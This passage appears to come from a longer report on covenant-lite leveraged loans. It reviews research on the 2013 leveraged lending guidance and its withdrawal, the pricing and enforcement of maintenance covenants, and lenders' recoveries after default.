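Many banks were unsure how far the guidance applied to them, and few complied at first. In the late summer of 2014 the agencies sent several banks formal warnings, and on November 7 they published answers to frequently asked questions, which researchers call the clarification. Elliot Ganz, head of advocacy at the LSTA, recalls in an interview for *What the Rescission of the 2013 Leveraged Lending Guidance Means* (Ocejo 2026) that debt of six times EBITDA became "sort of a red line" for banks. Press reports at the time also stressed the agencies' concern about missing covenants.

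The guidance applied to banks that arranged leveraged loans, even if they sold the whole loan afterwards, but not to non-bank arrangers such as Jefferies Finance. This gave Abuzov and colleagues a way to test whether lenders compete through covenants. After November 2014, banks found it harder to offer covenant-lite loans, while non-banks could continue as before. If borrowers care about covenants, we would expect some of them to have moved from banks to non-banks.

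Abuzov and colleagues studied leveraged loans from 2012 to 2018 and found that borrowers became more likely to move from banks to non-banks after the clarification. The non-bank share of new loans to companies that had last borrowed from a bank rose from 3.3% to 5.1%. Among the companies that made this move, the covenant-lite share rose from 12% to 74%. The share of non-bank borrowers that switched to a bank fell from 47% to 36%.

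These raw figures could reflect other differences between the two groups, so the study also compared changes in bank borrowers' behavior with changes among companies that had last borrowed from non-banks. Relative to those companies, bank borrowers became 14 to 37 percentage points more likely to take their next loan from a new lender, depending on the statistical controls. The estimate was highest with the strictest controls. Their usual banks also became about 19 percentage points less likely to offer them a covenant-lite loan.

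The most telling result is that borrowers became more likely to switch to new lenders that offered covenant-lite loans, but no more likely to switch to ones that required maintenance covenants. If borrowers had left because banks were cutting back on lending in general, both kinds of switching should have increased. Borrowers that had previously had a covenant-lite loan were especially likely to leave.

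Banks kept many of their borrowers by charging less. Their interest rates fell 0.49 percentage points relative to those of non-banks. Abuzov and colleagues treat this as roughly the market price of covenants. The estimate may be a little high, because banks also shortened their loans by about two months and asked for collateral slightly more often, and part of the discount probably compensated borrowers for those changes.

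This result looks inconsistent with the lower spreads that Badoer and colleagues found on covenant-lite loans, but the studies made different comparisons.

| Study | Comparison | Cost of a covenant-lite loan relative to a covenant-heavy one |
|---|---|---|
| Becker and Ivashina | Companies refinancing covenant-heavy loans soon after the crisis | About 0.7 points higher |
| Becker and Ivashina | The same comparison in the years up to 2014 | About the same |
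| Badoer and colleagues | Different borrowers with the same credit rating, 2005–2018 | 0.43 to 0.65 points lower |
| Abuzov and colleagues | Loans from banks and non-banks after the 2014 clarification | About 0.49 points higher |

Badoer and colleagues compared different borrowers, and the sponsors lenders trust most may get both a low spread and no quarterly test. Abuzov and colleagues used a rule change that individual borrowers and banks had not chosen, so their figure is a better guide to what the same company would pay to avoid covenants. Their figure also fits with the price of zero that Becker and Ivashina found just before the clarification. Borrowers had to pay for covenant-lite loans again once regulators had restricted some of the lenders offering them.

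The effect on the whole market was modest. Abuzov and colleagues estimate that banks lost about 1.2% of market share, though the statistical evidence for this is fairly weak. In slides on the same research, they report that loans arranged by non-banks grew by about $30 billion. The number of non-banks among the 15 leading arrangers of covenant-lite loans rose from two to four. Borrowers with poor credit ratings were the most likely to switch to non-banks or stop taking leveraged loans.

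Other researchers disagree about parts of this account. Schenck and Shi (2022) found that non-banks took a larger part in bank-arranged loans after the original guidance, but that the clarification reversed the trend. Their data covered only loans arranged by large regulated banks. Abuzov and colleagues could compare banks with non-bank arrangers, but their sample included only about 400 loans arranged by non-banks and roughly 4,000 arranged by banks.

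Their results and those of Prilmeier and Stulz, who found that strict regulation increased covenant-lite lending, could both be right. Stress tests and similar rules gave banks a reason to arrange loans that they could sell quickly, while the guidance discouraged them from leaving out covenants. A strictly regulated bank could have arranged more covenant-lite loans than other banks over the whole period and still have lost market share to non-banks after 2014.

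### The guidance today

On December 5, 2025, two of the three agencies, the OCC and the FDIC, withdrew both the guidance and the clarification. In a joint statement, they said the documents had been too restrictive and had pushed leveraged lending toward companies that bank regulators do not supervise (OCC, 2025). The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had also found that the guidance counted as a rule and should have been submitted to Congress. The agencies never submitted it.

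Abuzov and colleagues say the guidance ended with that finding, which they date to 2018, and report evidence that the guidance's effects then reversed. Ganz recalls that little changed at the time. The finding weakened the guidance, but the agencies did not formally withdraw it for several more years.

The OCC and FDIC replaced the guidance with eight general principles. Each bank now decides what counts as a leveraged loan. It should still consider whether borrowers can reduce their debt over a reasonable period, and it should monitor their ability to refinance. None of the principles mentions covenants.

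The Federal Reserve did not join the withdrawal. Tess Virmani of the LSTA told Ocejo in an interview published in February 2026 that it still had not. In July 2026 the Federal Reserve still had the *Interagency Guidance on Leveraged Lending* (2013) on its website, with no notice of withdrawal. The law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Leveraged Lending Guidance Withdrawn by OCC and FDIC* (2025) calls it an open question whether the remaining guidance has any legal effect.

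The withdrawal of the guidance will probably not change loan terms much. The OCC and FDIC blame the guidance for a significant drop in banks' share of leveraged lending, but the estimate by Abuzov and colleagues suggests it caused only a small drop. Ganz, whose association represents the loan market, says the guidance was "by no means the main driver" of private credit's growth. He expects banks to make some loans they would previously have avoided, but no big change in the kinds of deals they arrange.

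### How much competition explains

In the syndicated market, the effect of competition is hard to separate from the effect of the change in who lends, because the same inflows brought more money and spread loans among more lenders. The two are easier to separate in private credit. In Montgomery and Lyon's data, covenant-lite loans rose from a tenth to almost half of deals for larger American borrowers in two years. Private credit funds have few co-lenders, so they can negotiate fairly easily after a breach. They also tend to keep their loans, so ease of resale matters less to them. And sponsors can hardly have become trustworthy enough in two years to explain the increase.

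The most likely explanation is that the funds feared losing these borrowers. Companies of this size can often borrow in the syndicated market, where covenant-lite terms are standard, and Ganz describes a lot of movement between the two markets. Smaller companies have fewer alternatives, and in Europe their private loans still almost always have maintenance covenants. This is the pattern competition would produce, but one law firm's deals are not enough evidence to establish that competition caused it.

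Competition alone probably didn't start the change in syndicated loans. Banks competed for leveraged borrowers before the mid-2000s too, and they kept maintenance covenants in almost every loan. The market then gained a large number of funds that had little use for a quarterly covenant test. Some would have struggled to coordinate after a breach, and some had investors who focused more on yield. Once these funds were lending, competition made it hard for other lenders to insist on stricter terms.

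No study separates the effects of the two causes. Inflows explain about half of the variation in the covenant-lite share up to 2014, but they reflect both. Competition probably explains a large part of the change, especially in recent years, when terms kept loosening even though funds already dominated the market. It worked mainly by making covenants expensive for lenders to keep. If the estimate by Abuzov and colleagues is about right, a lender that insisted on quarterly tests had to accept roughly $2.5 million less a year on a $500 million loan or risk losing the borrower. Most lenders evidently decided that the tests were worth less than that.

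## Would lenders have enforced the covenants they gave up?

A covenant helps lenders only if they would enforce it, or if the borrower behaves differently because they might. Lenders who gave up the quarterly test may have been careless or may have expected to excuse most breaches anyway. *When Are Financial Covenants Relevant?* (Davydenko, Elkamhi and Salerno, 2020) argues that lenders to heavily indebted companies would have excused them, because enforcement would have cost more than it brought in.

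### When a waiver pays better

In their simplest model, a company has one loan and owns assets that it cannot sell outside bankruptcy. It cannot borrow elsewhere or renegotiate. It breaches its covenant when the value of its assets falls to a set level. The lenders can then either demand full repayment, which forces the company into a bankruptcy whose costs use up part of the assets, or waive the covenant permanently and leave the owners in charge.

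Suppose the company owes 100, its assets are worth 95 at the breach, and bankruptcy costs 20% of their value. Enforcement brings the lenders 76. If they waive, suppose there is a 60% chance that the assets recover to about 108 and the company repays in full, and a 40% chance that the assets fall to 75 and the company goes bankrupt, leaving the lenders with 60. The waived loan is worth 84 (60% of 100 plus 40% of 60).

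| Expected share of the 95 | Lenders enforce | Lenders waive |
|---|---|---|
| Lenders | 76 | 84 |
| Owners | 0 | 5 |
| Bankruptcy costs | 19 | 6 |

If the lenders waive the test, they give 5 to the owners but avoid 13 in expected bankruptcy costs. If they would never enforce the test, they lose nothing by leaving it out of the contract.

If the borrower breaches the covenant while the assets are still worth 130, bankruptcy leaves 104, enough to repay the loan in full. A waiver would only expose the lenders to the risk of a later loss, so they enforce. With these bankruptcy costs, enforcement repays them in full whenever the assets are worth at least 125 at the breach.

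Lenders cannot always set the test that high, because a heavily indebted company may start below it. Suppose a company borrows 100 against assets of 110. To pass on the first day, it needs a test set below 110, where enforcement would yield less than 88. More generally, in this model a covenant is useless if the loan is worth more than the assets would be after bankruptcy costs. If bankruptcy costs 30% of the assets, which Davydenko and colleagues take as a rough benchmark, covenants stop mattering once debt exceeds about 70% of the company's value.

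In the model, covenants are most useful when a company has a moderate amount of debt. Lenders may be unsure how healthy such a company is, and would normally charge more because of that uncertainty. If they know the company will breach a covenant while its assets still cover the loan, the uncertainty matters much less and they can charge less.

### What happens when the assumptions change

Lenders and borrowers do renegotiate, which greatly affects the result. If talks cost 3% of the assets and the lenders can claim the rest, they get about 92 at the same breach, compared with 84 from a waiver. The covenant is then valuable, and remains so until the cost of negotiating reaches about 12% of the assets.

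The lenders' gain also depends on how much the owners can keep. In the fuller version of the model, the two sides split what they save by avoiding bankruptcy. If they split it equally, the lenders get their 76 plus half of the remaining 16, or about 84, which is no better than waiving. A sponsor that has made the same calculation may also doubt that the lenders would force a bankruptcy, since doing so would leave them with 76. But lenders also have milder remedies, such as default interest, that need not cause a bankruptcy.

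Davydenko and colleagues found that covenants can disappear in the fuller model even when renegotiation costs nothing, though for a different reason. Lenders would find the covenant valuable, but the owners of a heavily indebted company would expect to breach it so often that they prefer to leave it out. This explains why borrowers don't want covenants, and it is less reassuring to lenders than the claim that covenants are worthless to them.

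The model also assumes that the company's investments stay the same whoever is in control. Suppose instead that a waiver lets the owners take a gamble that will leave the assets worth either 150 or 30, with equal odds. The owners' stake rises from 5 to 25. The lenders' claim falls to 62, because they recover only 24 if the gamble fails. They would do better to enforce and take 76. Davydenko and colleagues deliberately leave such gambles out of the model. They think the incurrence covenants that covenant-lite loans keep are the right protection against them, but that is less reassuring now that the baskets have grown so large.

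A sample of 6,539 American loan packages from 2000 to 2019 broadly fits the argument. Covenant-lite borrowers had average leverage of 46%, against 37% for the others. More than half of the loans in each of the three most leveraged deciles were covenant-lite. Volatile businesses are also risky, but they were no more likely than others to get covenant-lite loans, which counts against the idea that investors were simply taking more risk for extra yield.

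The leverage levels fit the simple model less well. Average leverage is 46%, far below the 70% benchmark, so the model can explain most of these loans only if negotiation costs are high or there is some other cause. Among loans sold mainly to institutional investors, who are harder to bring together after a breach, the typical test had no force for companies in the middle of the leverage range or above. Among the other loans, it kept some force even for the most indebted companies, so high debt alone does not seem to make covenants useless.

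The price borrowers paid to avoid the test is also hard to explain if lenders would always have waived it. Abuzov and colleagues put that price at about half a percentage point a year, or $2.5 million on a $500 million loan. Waiver fees are too small to account for it. *Lender Forbearance* (Bird, Ertan and colleagues, 2020) puts the average fee at 0.32% of the loan, or $1.6 million on $500 million, so even a company that breached and paid once every five years would spend only $320,000 a year. Borrowers evidently feared something worse than the fees, such as losing credit or control.

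### Covenants as a diagnostic test

Lenders may also waive a breach because nothing is seriously wrong. Griffin and colleagues compare a financial covenant to a medical test, which can give a false positive when a company that is not in distress breaches, or a false negative when a distressed company passes. A tighter limit catches more distressed companies but also produces more false positives, which take time and money to resolve and give lenders a chance to exploit a sound borrower.

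The best limit depends partly on how well the test separates sound companies from distressed ones, and partly on the expected cost of false alarms relative to missed cases. Because most companies are sound, even a fairly accurate test can produce more false alarms than correct ones.

Griffin and colleagues read the filings in which American public companies disclosed new covenant violations. They counted a breach as real distress if the lenders raised the interest rate, reduced the amount they had promised to lend, required a repayment, or forced the company to sell assets or raise capital. They counted every other breach as a false alarm. They counted a company as a missed case if it reported no breach but filed for bankruptcy within a year.

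The share of public companies reporting any violation fell by about 70% between 1997 and 2019. New violations, meaning those by companies with none in the previous year, fell even more. The table applies the study's rates for new violations to 1,000 companies in an average year.

| Companies per 1,000 | 1997–2003 | 2012–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Distressed, with a breach | 39 | 9 |
| Distressed, with no breach | 15 | 9 |
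| Sound, with a breach | 50 | 5 |
| All new breaches | 89 | 14 |

Griffin and colleagues attribute 61% of the fall in new violations to fewer false alarms, 25% to less distress among public companies, and 14% to distressed companies that the tests no longer detected. The share of distressed companies detected stayed above 70% until about 2011, then fell to near 50%. If that share had stayed at 75%, the yearly rate of new violations would still have dropped from 8.9% to 1.8%, not far above the actual 1.3%.

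So most of the lost violations were ones that lenders would have waived without asking for much. The tests detected a smaller share of distressed companies, but fewer companies were in distress, so the number of missed cases per 1,000 companies fell. That could reverse in a bad recession. If half of distressed companies still passed their tests and the distress rate returned to its 1997–2003 level, the tests would miss about 26 cases per 1,000 companies a year, compared with 15 in that period.

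Better tests account for part of the improvement. Lenders replaced covenants based on the balance sheet, such as minimum net worth, with ones based on cash flow, which separate distressed companies from sound ones more reliably. But lenders also became much more willing to miss distress. Griffin and colleagues estimate that in 1997–2003, a result right at the limit was about three times as likely to come from a distressed company as from a sound one. By 2012–2019 it was about 30 times as likely, so lenders required much stronger evidence of distress before a test gave them any rights.

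Most of this change reflects a shift toward larger borrowers, which have always had looser covenants. The smallest quarter of companies by assets fell from about half of the sample in 1997 to less than a tenth in 2019, while the largest quarter grew from a tenth to nearly half. After adjusting for differences among borrowers, the researchers still find that lenders' tolerance for missed distress, relative to false alarms, rose by about 80%. Most of that rise came after the financial crisis, when interest rates were low and credit was plentiful.

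A waiver without conditions doesn't prove that the borrower was sound. In the earlier example, the lenders waive even though the company's assets no longer cover its debt, and this method would count that breach as a false alarm. Griffin and colleagues partly answer this objection by comparing the two groups. Companies whose lenders asked for nothing had less debt (32% of assets against 41%) and more cash than those whose lenders took action. Their operating cash flow was positive on average, while the other group's was negative. Most of the breaches counted as false alarms probably were false alarms, but in some cases the lenders may have seen trouble and had no better option than to wait.

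The results also apply only loosely to covenant-lite term loans. The sample is made up of public companies, many with investment-grade ratings, and excludes most sponsor-owned companies. It also includes breaches of any covenant in a loan package, even covenants that protect only the revolver. Covenant-lite term lenders can therefore probably act early on well under half of distressed borrowers.

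### How often lenders act on a breach

Bird and colleagues tried to measure enforcement directly. They followed 5,171 loan packages from 1996 to 2008 and used the borrowers' accounts to calculate when each company had crossed a limit in its contract. They checked whether the company had disclosed a material violation, which they treated as a sign that the lenders had enforced the covenant. They compared companies just on either side of a limit and estimated that lenders enforce about 11% of breaches. The rate stayed below 25% even for severe breaches.

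This is consistent with some lenders' own accounts. The study quotes one lender who wrote in 1975 that his institution refused a borrower's request, or asked for something in return, no more than about 5% of the time.

The 11% figure is probably too low, because databases can overstate the number of breaches. A company can appear to breach its covenant in a database and still pass under its contract's own definitions. Dyreng, Ferracuti, Hills and Kubic (2022), cited by Griffin and colleagues, warn that this kind of error exaggerates the number of breaches. Limits also change during a loan, and Luneva (2025) notes that many amendments that reset a test for years happen without any violation. A database that still holds the old limit would record a breach that never occurred.

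Bird and colleagues reran their estimates on loans whose covenants all have standard definitions, and the rate rose only to 13.4%. For loans that had not been renegotiated, it was between 10% and 12%. These checks help, but public companies generally have to report a breach even if their lenders have waived it, so it's hard to believe that nearly nine in ten real breaches never appeared in the filings.

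The comparisons between borrowers are more informative than the overall rate. Enforcement was 9 percentage points less likely for companies with access to the bond market, and 13 points less likely for large companies than for small ones. It was 5.5 points more likely when banks were tightening their lending standards. Covenants are thus most useful to lenders when the borrower cannot borrow elsewhere. Some of the gap between large and small companies could also come from the data, since large borrowers may negotiate more unusual definitions, but that would not explain why enforcement rises when credit is tight.

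Lender groups were 4 percentage points less likely to enforce covenants when their voting rules required more lenders to agree. However, enforcement was 3.9 percentage points more likely on loans with at least one institutional investor. This is some evidence against the view that funds had no use for covenants, although these loans date from before funds came to dominate the market.

Lenders who had let a breach pass in the previous year were also about 20 percentage points less likely than others to act on the next one. A borrower that has escaped enforcement once can reasonably expect to escape it again, which weakens the covenant as a deterrent.

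Private equity ownership makes lenders more lenient still. Haque and Kleymenova (2024), in *Private Equity and Debt Contract Enforcement*, used confidential data that bank supervisors collect on large shared loans. They found that sponsor-owned companies violate covenants more often than similar companies without a sponsor, but that lenders then cut their credit, raise their spreads and shorten their loans by less. They attribute the leniency to sponsors' reputations, repeat business with the same lenders and greater bargaining power. Sponsors own most covenant-lite borrowers, so a quarterly test would have had the least effect on these companies.

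Some lenders have little reason to enforce covenants because they expect full repayment anyway. Jang (2025), in *Senior Lender Monitoring and Bankruptcy Inefficiency*, traced the loans of 290 large American companies over the five years before they went bankrupt. Banks relaxed the covenants of more than half of the companies. The share with a general limit on debt or interest costs fell from 70% to 40%, while springing covenants and minimum cash requirements became more common. Banks were most likely to loosen their monitoring when the collateral would cover everything they were owed.

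This is almost the opposite of Davydenko and colleagues' model, where lenders hold back because bankruptcy would cost them too much. If a bank has the first claim to 40 of the 95 in the earlier example, it recovers its money even after bankruptcy costs of 19. The creditors behind it bear the loss, and they often have no covenant of their own. However, Jang's sample contains only companies that failed, so it leaves out any that a bank rescued by stepping in early. It shows how lenders can fail to act, but it can't be used to estimate how often they do.

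### What lenders change when they step in

When lenders do act, they can change a company considerably. *How Does Financing Impact Investment?* (Chava and Roberts, 2008) studied companies with covenants on net worth or on the ratio of short-term assets to short-term debts, which both have fairly standard definitions. If a covenant requires net worth of $1 billion, a company with $0.95 billion should be much like one with $1.05 billion, except that its lenders can demand repayment. After a violation, companies' quarterly capital spending fell 13% from its earlier level, a drop equal to about 1% of their capital.

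*Creditor Control Rights, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value* (Nini, Smith and Sufi, 2009) examined the covenant violations that American public companies reported from 1996 to 2008 and found effects on management as well. The chance that a company would force out its chief executive rose from about 1.5% a quarter before a violation to roughly 4% in the quarter after it. Companies also became much more likely to hire turnaround specialists. Company assets had grown by 10% in the year before the violation, and shrank by 6% in the year after.

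Most of these companies were not close to failure. Among those with a credit rating, the typical one was rated BB, a grade at which about 1% of companies miss a payment within a year. Digital Generation Systems, one example in the study, broke its leverage covenant in September 2005. Its lenders waived the breach but cut its revolving credit line from $15 million to $4.5 million, raised its interest spread by a percentage point, halved its permitted capital spending and tightened the limits on dividends. The company had strong cash flow the following year.

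That recovery was fairly typical. Operating cash flow fell for five quarters before the average violation, then rose by about 5% of assets, at an annual rate, over the next three quarters. The companies' shares then beat comparable investments by about 5% a year. Nini and colleagues tested whether this was just the rebound expected after a bad spell and concluded that it was not. If they are right, lenders who stepped in raised the value of the whole company rather than merely taking value from its owners.

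*Creditor Control Rights and Resource Allocation within Firms* (Ersahin, Irani and Le) used census data on individual workplaces and found that companies that violated covenants cut jobs and investment mainly in side businesses and at their less productive sites. The cuts were concentrated at companies whose managers had been serving shareholders badly and at those whose main lenders knew the industry. *Creditor Control Rights and Board Independence* (Ferreira, Ferreira and Mariano, 2018) found that the number of independent directors rose by about 24% after violations, and that most of the new directors had links to creditors.

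A covenant can also affect companies that never breach it, and counting enforced breaches misses this effect. In *Financial Covenants, Firm Financing, and Investment*, Adler (2025) built a model of how companies borrow and invest, and estimated that total investment is 4.7% higher with financial covenants than without them. In the model, companies also bear costs to avoid violations, but the benefits are larger.

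The evidence on lender intervention suggests that covenants matter, but it comes mostly from a different kind of loan from those that became covenant-lite. In Chava and Roberts's sample, quarterly investment fell by 2.3% of capital after a violation when the company had a single lender, but by only 0.3% when it had a large group of lenders. Chava and Roberts think large groups may have less need to intervene, because borrowing from many lenders can itself discipline a company. Large groups may also find it hard to agree. Either way, quarterly tests had little effect on investment at companies with many lenders, which were the first to move to covenant-lite loans.

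Lenders in the syndicated market therefore probably gave up much less than the average effect of a violation would suggest, particularly on loans to large companies with powerful sponsors. In private credit, by contrast, a fund that lends alone can enforce a covenant without persuading anyone else, much like the single lenders in Chava and Roberts's study. When such funds dropped the quarterly test for almost half of their larger American borrowers, they may have given up a right they could have used well, though sponsors' bargaining power would still have limited how often they used it.

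## Do covenant-lite lenders recover less after a default?

The simplest comparison suggests that covenant-lite lenders recover less after a default. Between 2023 and mid-2025, first-lien lenders recovered an average of 57% on covenant-lite loans and 66% on covenant-heavy ones, according to Moody's figures reported by InvestmentNews. On a $500 million loan, that gap is worth $45 million. It is larger than we would expect if lenders would have waived most breaches anyway, because losing the quarterly test should then make little difference to recoveries.

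Moody's has tracked these rates since the 2008 financial crisis, and its long-run averages are 64% and 75%. Recoveries have therefore fallen on both kinds of loan. Missing covenants can't explain the fall on loans that had them, so something else must also have reduced recoveries.

The 66% figure is also fragile. Moody's data covered 31 resolved bankruptcies and 48 completed distressed exchanges, in which a struggling company gives lenders something worth less than they are owed to avoid default. Only seven of the loans were covenant-heavy. If one of them had recovered 30% instead of 93%, the covenant-heavy average would have dropped by nine points and the gap disappeared.

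Combining bankruptcies and distressed exchanges can also distort the comparison, because lenders usually recover more in an exchange. Fitch, another ratings agency, puts recoveries in distressed exchanges at about 72% in 2025, according to LSTA's *U.S. DDE Recoveries Continued to Outperform Bankruptcy Recoveries*. For companies that left bankruptcy that year, Fitch's average for first-lien debt was 43%. At those rates, a group of defaulted loans with 60% exchanges would recover about 60% on average, and a group with 30% exchanges about 52%. A difference in the mix could therefore produce a gap as large as the one Moody's reported, or hide part of a larger one.

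Moody's Ratings does not appear to have updated the comparison, since its June 2026 *Discussion paper on recovery analysis for corporate debt instruments* still relies on the September 2025 report. Newer figures cover first-lien debt as a whole and show lower recoveries. Swedroe (2026), in *The Hidden Risk in 'Senior Secured' Loans*, notes that Fitch's 43% was the lowest in a series that starts in 2016 and averages 62%. He also cites a J.P. Morgan average of 33% as of July 2026, but warns that the two firms measure different things. Wittenberg (2026), in *Debt Deals Drop Ch. 11 Recoveries To 10-Year Low, Fitch Says*, links the fall to restructurings that companies carried out before bankruptcy. Few widely sold loans still have maintenance covenants, so these averages mostly describe covenant-lite loans and offer little basis for comparing them with other loans.

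### When to measure a recovery

Analysts expected lower recoveries on covenant-lite loans before they had many defaults to study. Standard & Poor's estimated that recoveries would be about 8–14% lower than for equivalent borrowers with full maintenance covenants, according to the Risk.net news item *Cov-lite will lead to lower recoveries*.

The LSTA (2018) summarized an early Fitch test using companies that defaulted in 2016. Thirty days after default, covenant-lite loans traded at 64% of face value and covenant-heavy loans at 83%. By the time the companies emerged from bankruptcy, the order had reversed, with covenant-lite loans at 82% and covenant-heavy loans at 63%.

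Many of the 2016 defaulters were energy companies and retailers, whose debt had fallen sharply in price during the downturn. One bad year in two industries is weak evidence about covenants in general. But the reversal is a good reason to distrust recovery figures based on prices soon after default, which partly reflect how nervous buyers are.

### Two larger comparisons

Davydenko and colleagues searched Moody's recovery database for every defaulted covenant-lite loan with a known final outcome. They found 103 term loans and 16 revolvers, which they compared with 895 term loans and 881 revolvers that were covenant-heavy. They measured recoveries when each default was resolved, then discounted them to the date of default at the loan's own interest rate.

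Covenant-lite lenders recovered 56.7% on average, compared with 76% for covenant-heavy lenders. The median recovery was 55.6% for covenant-lite loans and 100% for covenant-heavy loans, so lenders recovered the full amount on at least half of the covenant-heavy loans.

However, the two groups contained very different loans. Among the covenant-heavy loans, 85.5% had first claim on the company's assets, compared with 48.7% of the covenant-lite loans. Revolvers, which tend to recover more than term loans, made up half of the covenant-heavy loans but only about one in eight of the covenant-lite loans.

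Davydenko and colleagues estimated that a loan with a second claim on the assets recovers about 25 points less than one with a first claim, and a loan ranked third or lower about 46 points less. They also estimated that term loans recover about 9 points less than revolvers. By those estimates, the difference in ranking between the two groups accounts for about 11 points of the original 19.5-point gap, and the difference in loan type for about 3. The missing covenants might account for the remaining gap of slightly under 5 points.

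Badoer and colleagues used a smaller but more uniform sample of 216 term loans to 119 American companies that went bankrupt between 2005 and 2018. Recoveries averaged 67.6% on the 156 covenant-heavy loans and 55.9% on the 60 covenant-lite ones. The covenant-lite loans again ranked lower. The researchers found no statistically significant difference in recoveries after adjusting for rank, or when they looked only at secured loans with the highest rank.

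The table gives both sets of estimates. The last column is a 95% confidence interval calculated from the published t-statistics, and gives a rough range for the true difference.

| Study and adjustment | Covenant-lite recovery minus covenant-heavy, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Davydenko and colleagues, no adjustment | −19.5 | −28 to −11 |
| Adjusted for loan type | −14.1 | −23 to −5 |
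| Adjusted for rank | −7.0 | −16 to +2 |
| Adjusted for rank and loan type | −4.8 | −14 to +4 |
| Also adjusted for how Moody's measured the recovery | +0.6 | −9 to +10 |
| Badoer and colleagues, adjusted for rank | +4.0 | −9 to +17 |
| Also adjusted for company debt, industry, year and outcome of the bankruptcy | −7.8 | −20 to +5 |
| Highest-ranked loans only | −5.8 | −23 to +11 |
| Highest-ranked loans only, with similar adjustments | −6.7 | −22 to +9 |

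Davydenko and colleagues' last estimate is the most favorable to covenant-lite loans in their study, but it depends on a debatable adjustment. Moody's usually values a recovery by what lenders received in the settlement, but it sometimes uses the loan's trading price, and it did so unusually often for covenant-lite loans. Recoveries based on trading prices were about 27 points lower than others, even among loans of the same type and rank.

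The adjustment corrects an error if trading prices are too low because few people buy defaulted loans. But if Moody's tends to use trading prices in cases that went badly, the adjustment removes some of the losses the study is meant to measure. Davydenko and colleagues suggest that Moody's may use these prices more often for loans with weaker collateral. That possibility makes the estimate of 4.8 points safer to rely on than the estimate of roughly zero.

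### Too few defaults to rule out a gap

Both studies conclude that covenants make no statistically significant difference to recoveries after accounting for other features of the loans. This does not show that the difference is zero. Seven of the eight adjusted or restricted estimates in the table are compatible with Moody's nine-point gap, and so is the eighth if its interval is rounded.

If the true difference were nine points, a standard significance test would have detected it only about half the time in Davydenko and colleagues' sample, and 20% to 30% of the time in Badoer and colleagues' samples. The two studies' results are also not independent, because both took their recoveries from Moody's data and many of the same defaults probably appear in both.

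Recovery rates bear on the argument that sponsors' reputations replaced covenants. Badoer and colleagues reason that if powerful sponsors had forced lenders to accept worse terms, lenders would have lost more after defaults, and they cite similar recoveries as evidence that this didn't happen. Their data are too thin to support that conclusion, and three of their four estimates show covenant-lite lenders recovering 6 to 8 points less.

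### Companies that went bankrupt without a breach

Griffin and colleagues examined 403 bankruptcies of public companies between 1997 and 2020 and checked whether each company had reported a covenant violation in the previous year. About half had. They then compared recoveries across all of each company's debts, weighted by the amount owed.

Creditors recovered 11.4 points less when the company had reported no violation. The difference was about 10 points after adjusting for year, industry and features of the borrower, and the estimates ranged from 7 to 11 points. For comparison, Griffin and colleagues cite research that found recoveries about 7 points lower in recessions than in expansions. Their own recovery figures are averages over all of a company's creditors, so the difference can't come from one group of lenders gaining at another's expense.

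But these companies were not necessarily covenant-lite borrowers. Some had covenants too loose to catch the problem, and others may have collapsed too quickly for a quarterly test to catch it. A company that loses a huge lawsuit or turns out to have false accounts might pass its last test and still leave very little for creditors. In such cases, the sudden collapse explains both the lack of a breach and the low recovery, and a tighter covenant would not have raised the recovery.

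The comparison is also biased in the opposite direction, because it leaves out the cases in which covenants helped most. If lenders use a breach to rescue a company, that company never goes bankrupt and so never enters the sample.

Griffin and colleagues' result conflicts less with the other two studies than it appears to, because some distressed companies with covenant-heavy loans never breach a covenant, and a covenant-lite borrower can still breach the covenant on its revolver. Suppose 75% of covenant-heavy borrowers and 25% of covenant-lite borrowers breach before bankruptcy, and an early breach raises recoveries by 10 points. The average recovery gap between the two kinds of loan would then be only 5 points, because the breach rates differ by 50 percentage points.

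Five points is close to most of the adjusted estimates, but too small to detect reliably in either study. It is a reasonable best guess at what the missing test costs lenders after a default, though the evidence is also consistent with no gap or with one of more than ten points.

### Stronger borrowers, delayed defaults

Lenders first gave covenant-lite terms to large companies and trusted sponsors. Lenders to these borrowers might have recovered more than average after a default whatever the loan terms. If so, the missing covenants did some harm even if covenant-lite lenders recovered as much as other lenders.

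Badoer and colleagues' data contain a sign of this. Each doubling of a company's total debt was associated with a recovery nearly 8 points higher, and the median covenant-lite borrower owed about $1.7 billion, twice as much as the median covenant-heavy borrower. After they adjusted for total debt and a few other factors, their full-sample estimate changed from covenant-lite loans recovering 4 points more to recovering 8 points less. Selection can also work the other way, since covenant-lite borrowers in Davydenko and colleagues' wider sample had more debt relative to their assets.

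Evidence is mixed on whether covenant-lite loans default more often than other loans. Badoer and colleagues reproduce S&P figures showing that covenant-lite loans in a large loan index had lower default rates. This may be partly because many of these loans were new while covenant-lite lending was growing quickly, and companies seldom default soon after borrowing.

Davydenko and colleagues followed about 22,000 loans to public companies and found that, before adjustments, covenant-lite loans were more likely to default. They write that the probability of default was 0.59% higher, but in their table 0.59 is a logit coefficient, which means the odds of default were about 80% higher. After they adjusted for leverage, the odds were about 30% higher and the difference was no longer statistically significant. The adjusted estimate is imprecise and is compatible with odds anywhere from a fifth lower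 than those of covenant-heavy loans to more than twice as high.

Default rates also depend on what counts as a default. *Private Credit Defaults Signal Growing Borrower Stress* (Noto, 2026) reports, citing the investment bank Houlihan Lokey, that private credit defaults nearly doubled in the third quarter of 2026 because of covenant breaches rather than missed payments. A covenant-lite borrower in the same condition would not have been counted in those figures.

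Counting early breaches as defaults raises the average recovery rate too. Suppose ten covenant-heavy and ten covenant-lite borrowers eventually fail, and lenders recover 60% of what each group owes. Five more covenant-heavy borrowers breach a covenant, restructure their loans and later repay in full. Counting those five as defaults raises the covenant-heavy recovery rate to 73%, while the covenant-lite rate stays at 60%, even though lenders to both groups lost the same amount.

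This could help explain some very high recoveries in private credit, where maintenance covenants are more common. According to GlobeSt's *Private Credit Defaults Surge to New High, Fitch Reports* (2026), 9.2% of the American private borrowers that Fitch monitors defaulted in 2025. First-lien lenders recovered everything in six of the eight resolved cases, and Fitch expected them to recover at least 70% in the other two. Early intervention may have helped, but eight cases are very few, and Fitch also counts restructurings agreed with lenders as defaults.

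Covenant-lite loans can delay a default as well as hide the warning signs. According to InvestmentNews, Moody's analysts think weak protections let struggling companies put off bankruptcy, often until they have lost much more of their value. A distressed exchange can have the same effect. About a quarter of companies that carry one out later go bankrupt or miss a payment, according to a Moody's study covered in Bloomberg Government's *Distressed-Debt Deals Often End in ‘Hard Default,’ Moody’s Warns* (2026). Alternative Credit Investor's *Rise in distressed restructurings may have ‘deferred’ private credit stress* (2026) reports that more than 70% of those later defaults happen within two years. Moody's Ratings finds that lenders often recover less from companies that default repeatedly than from those that default once.

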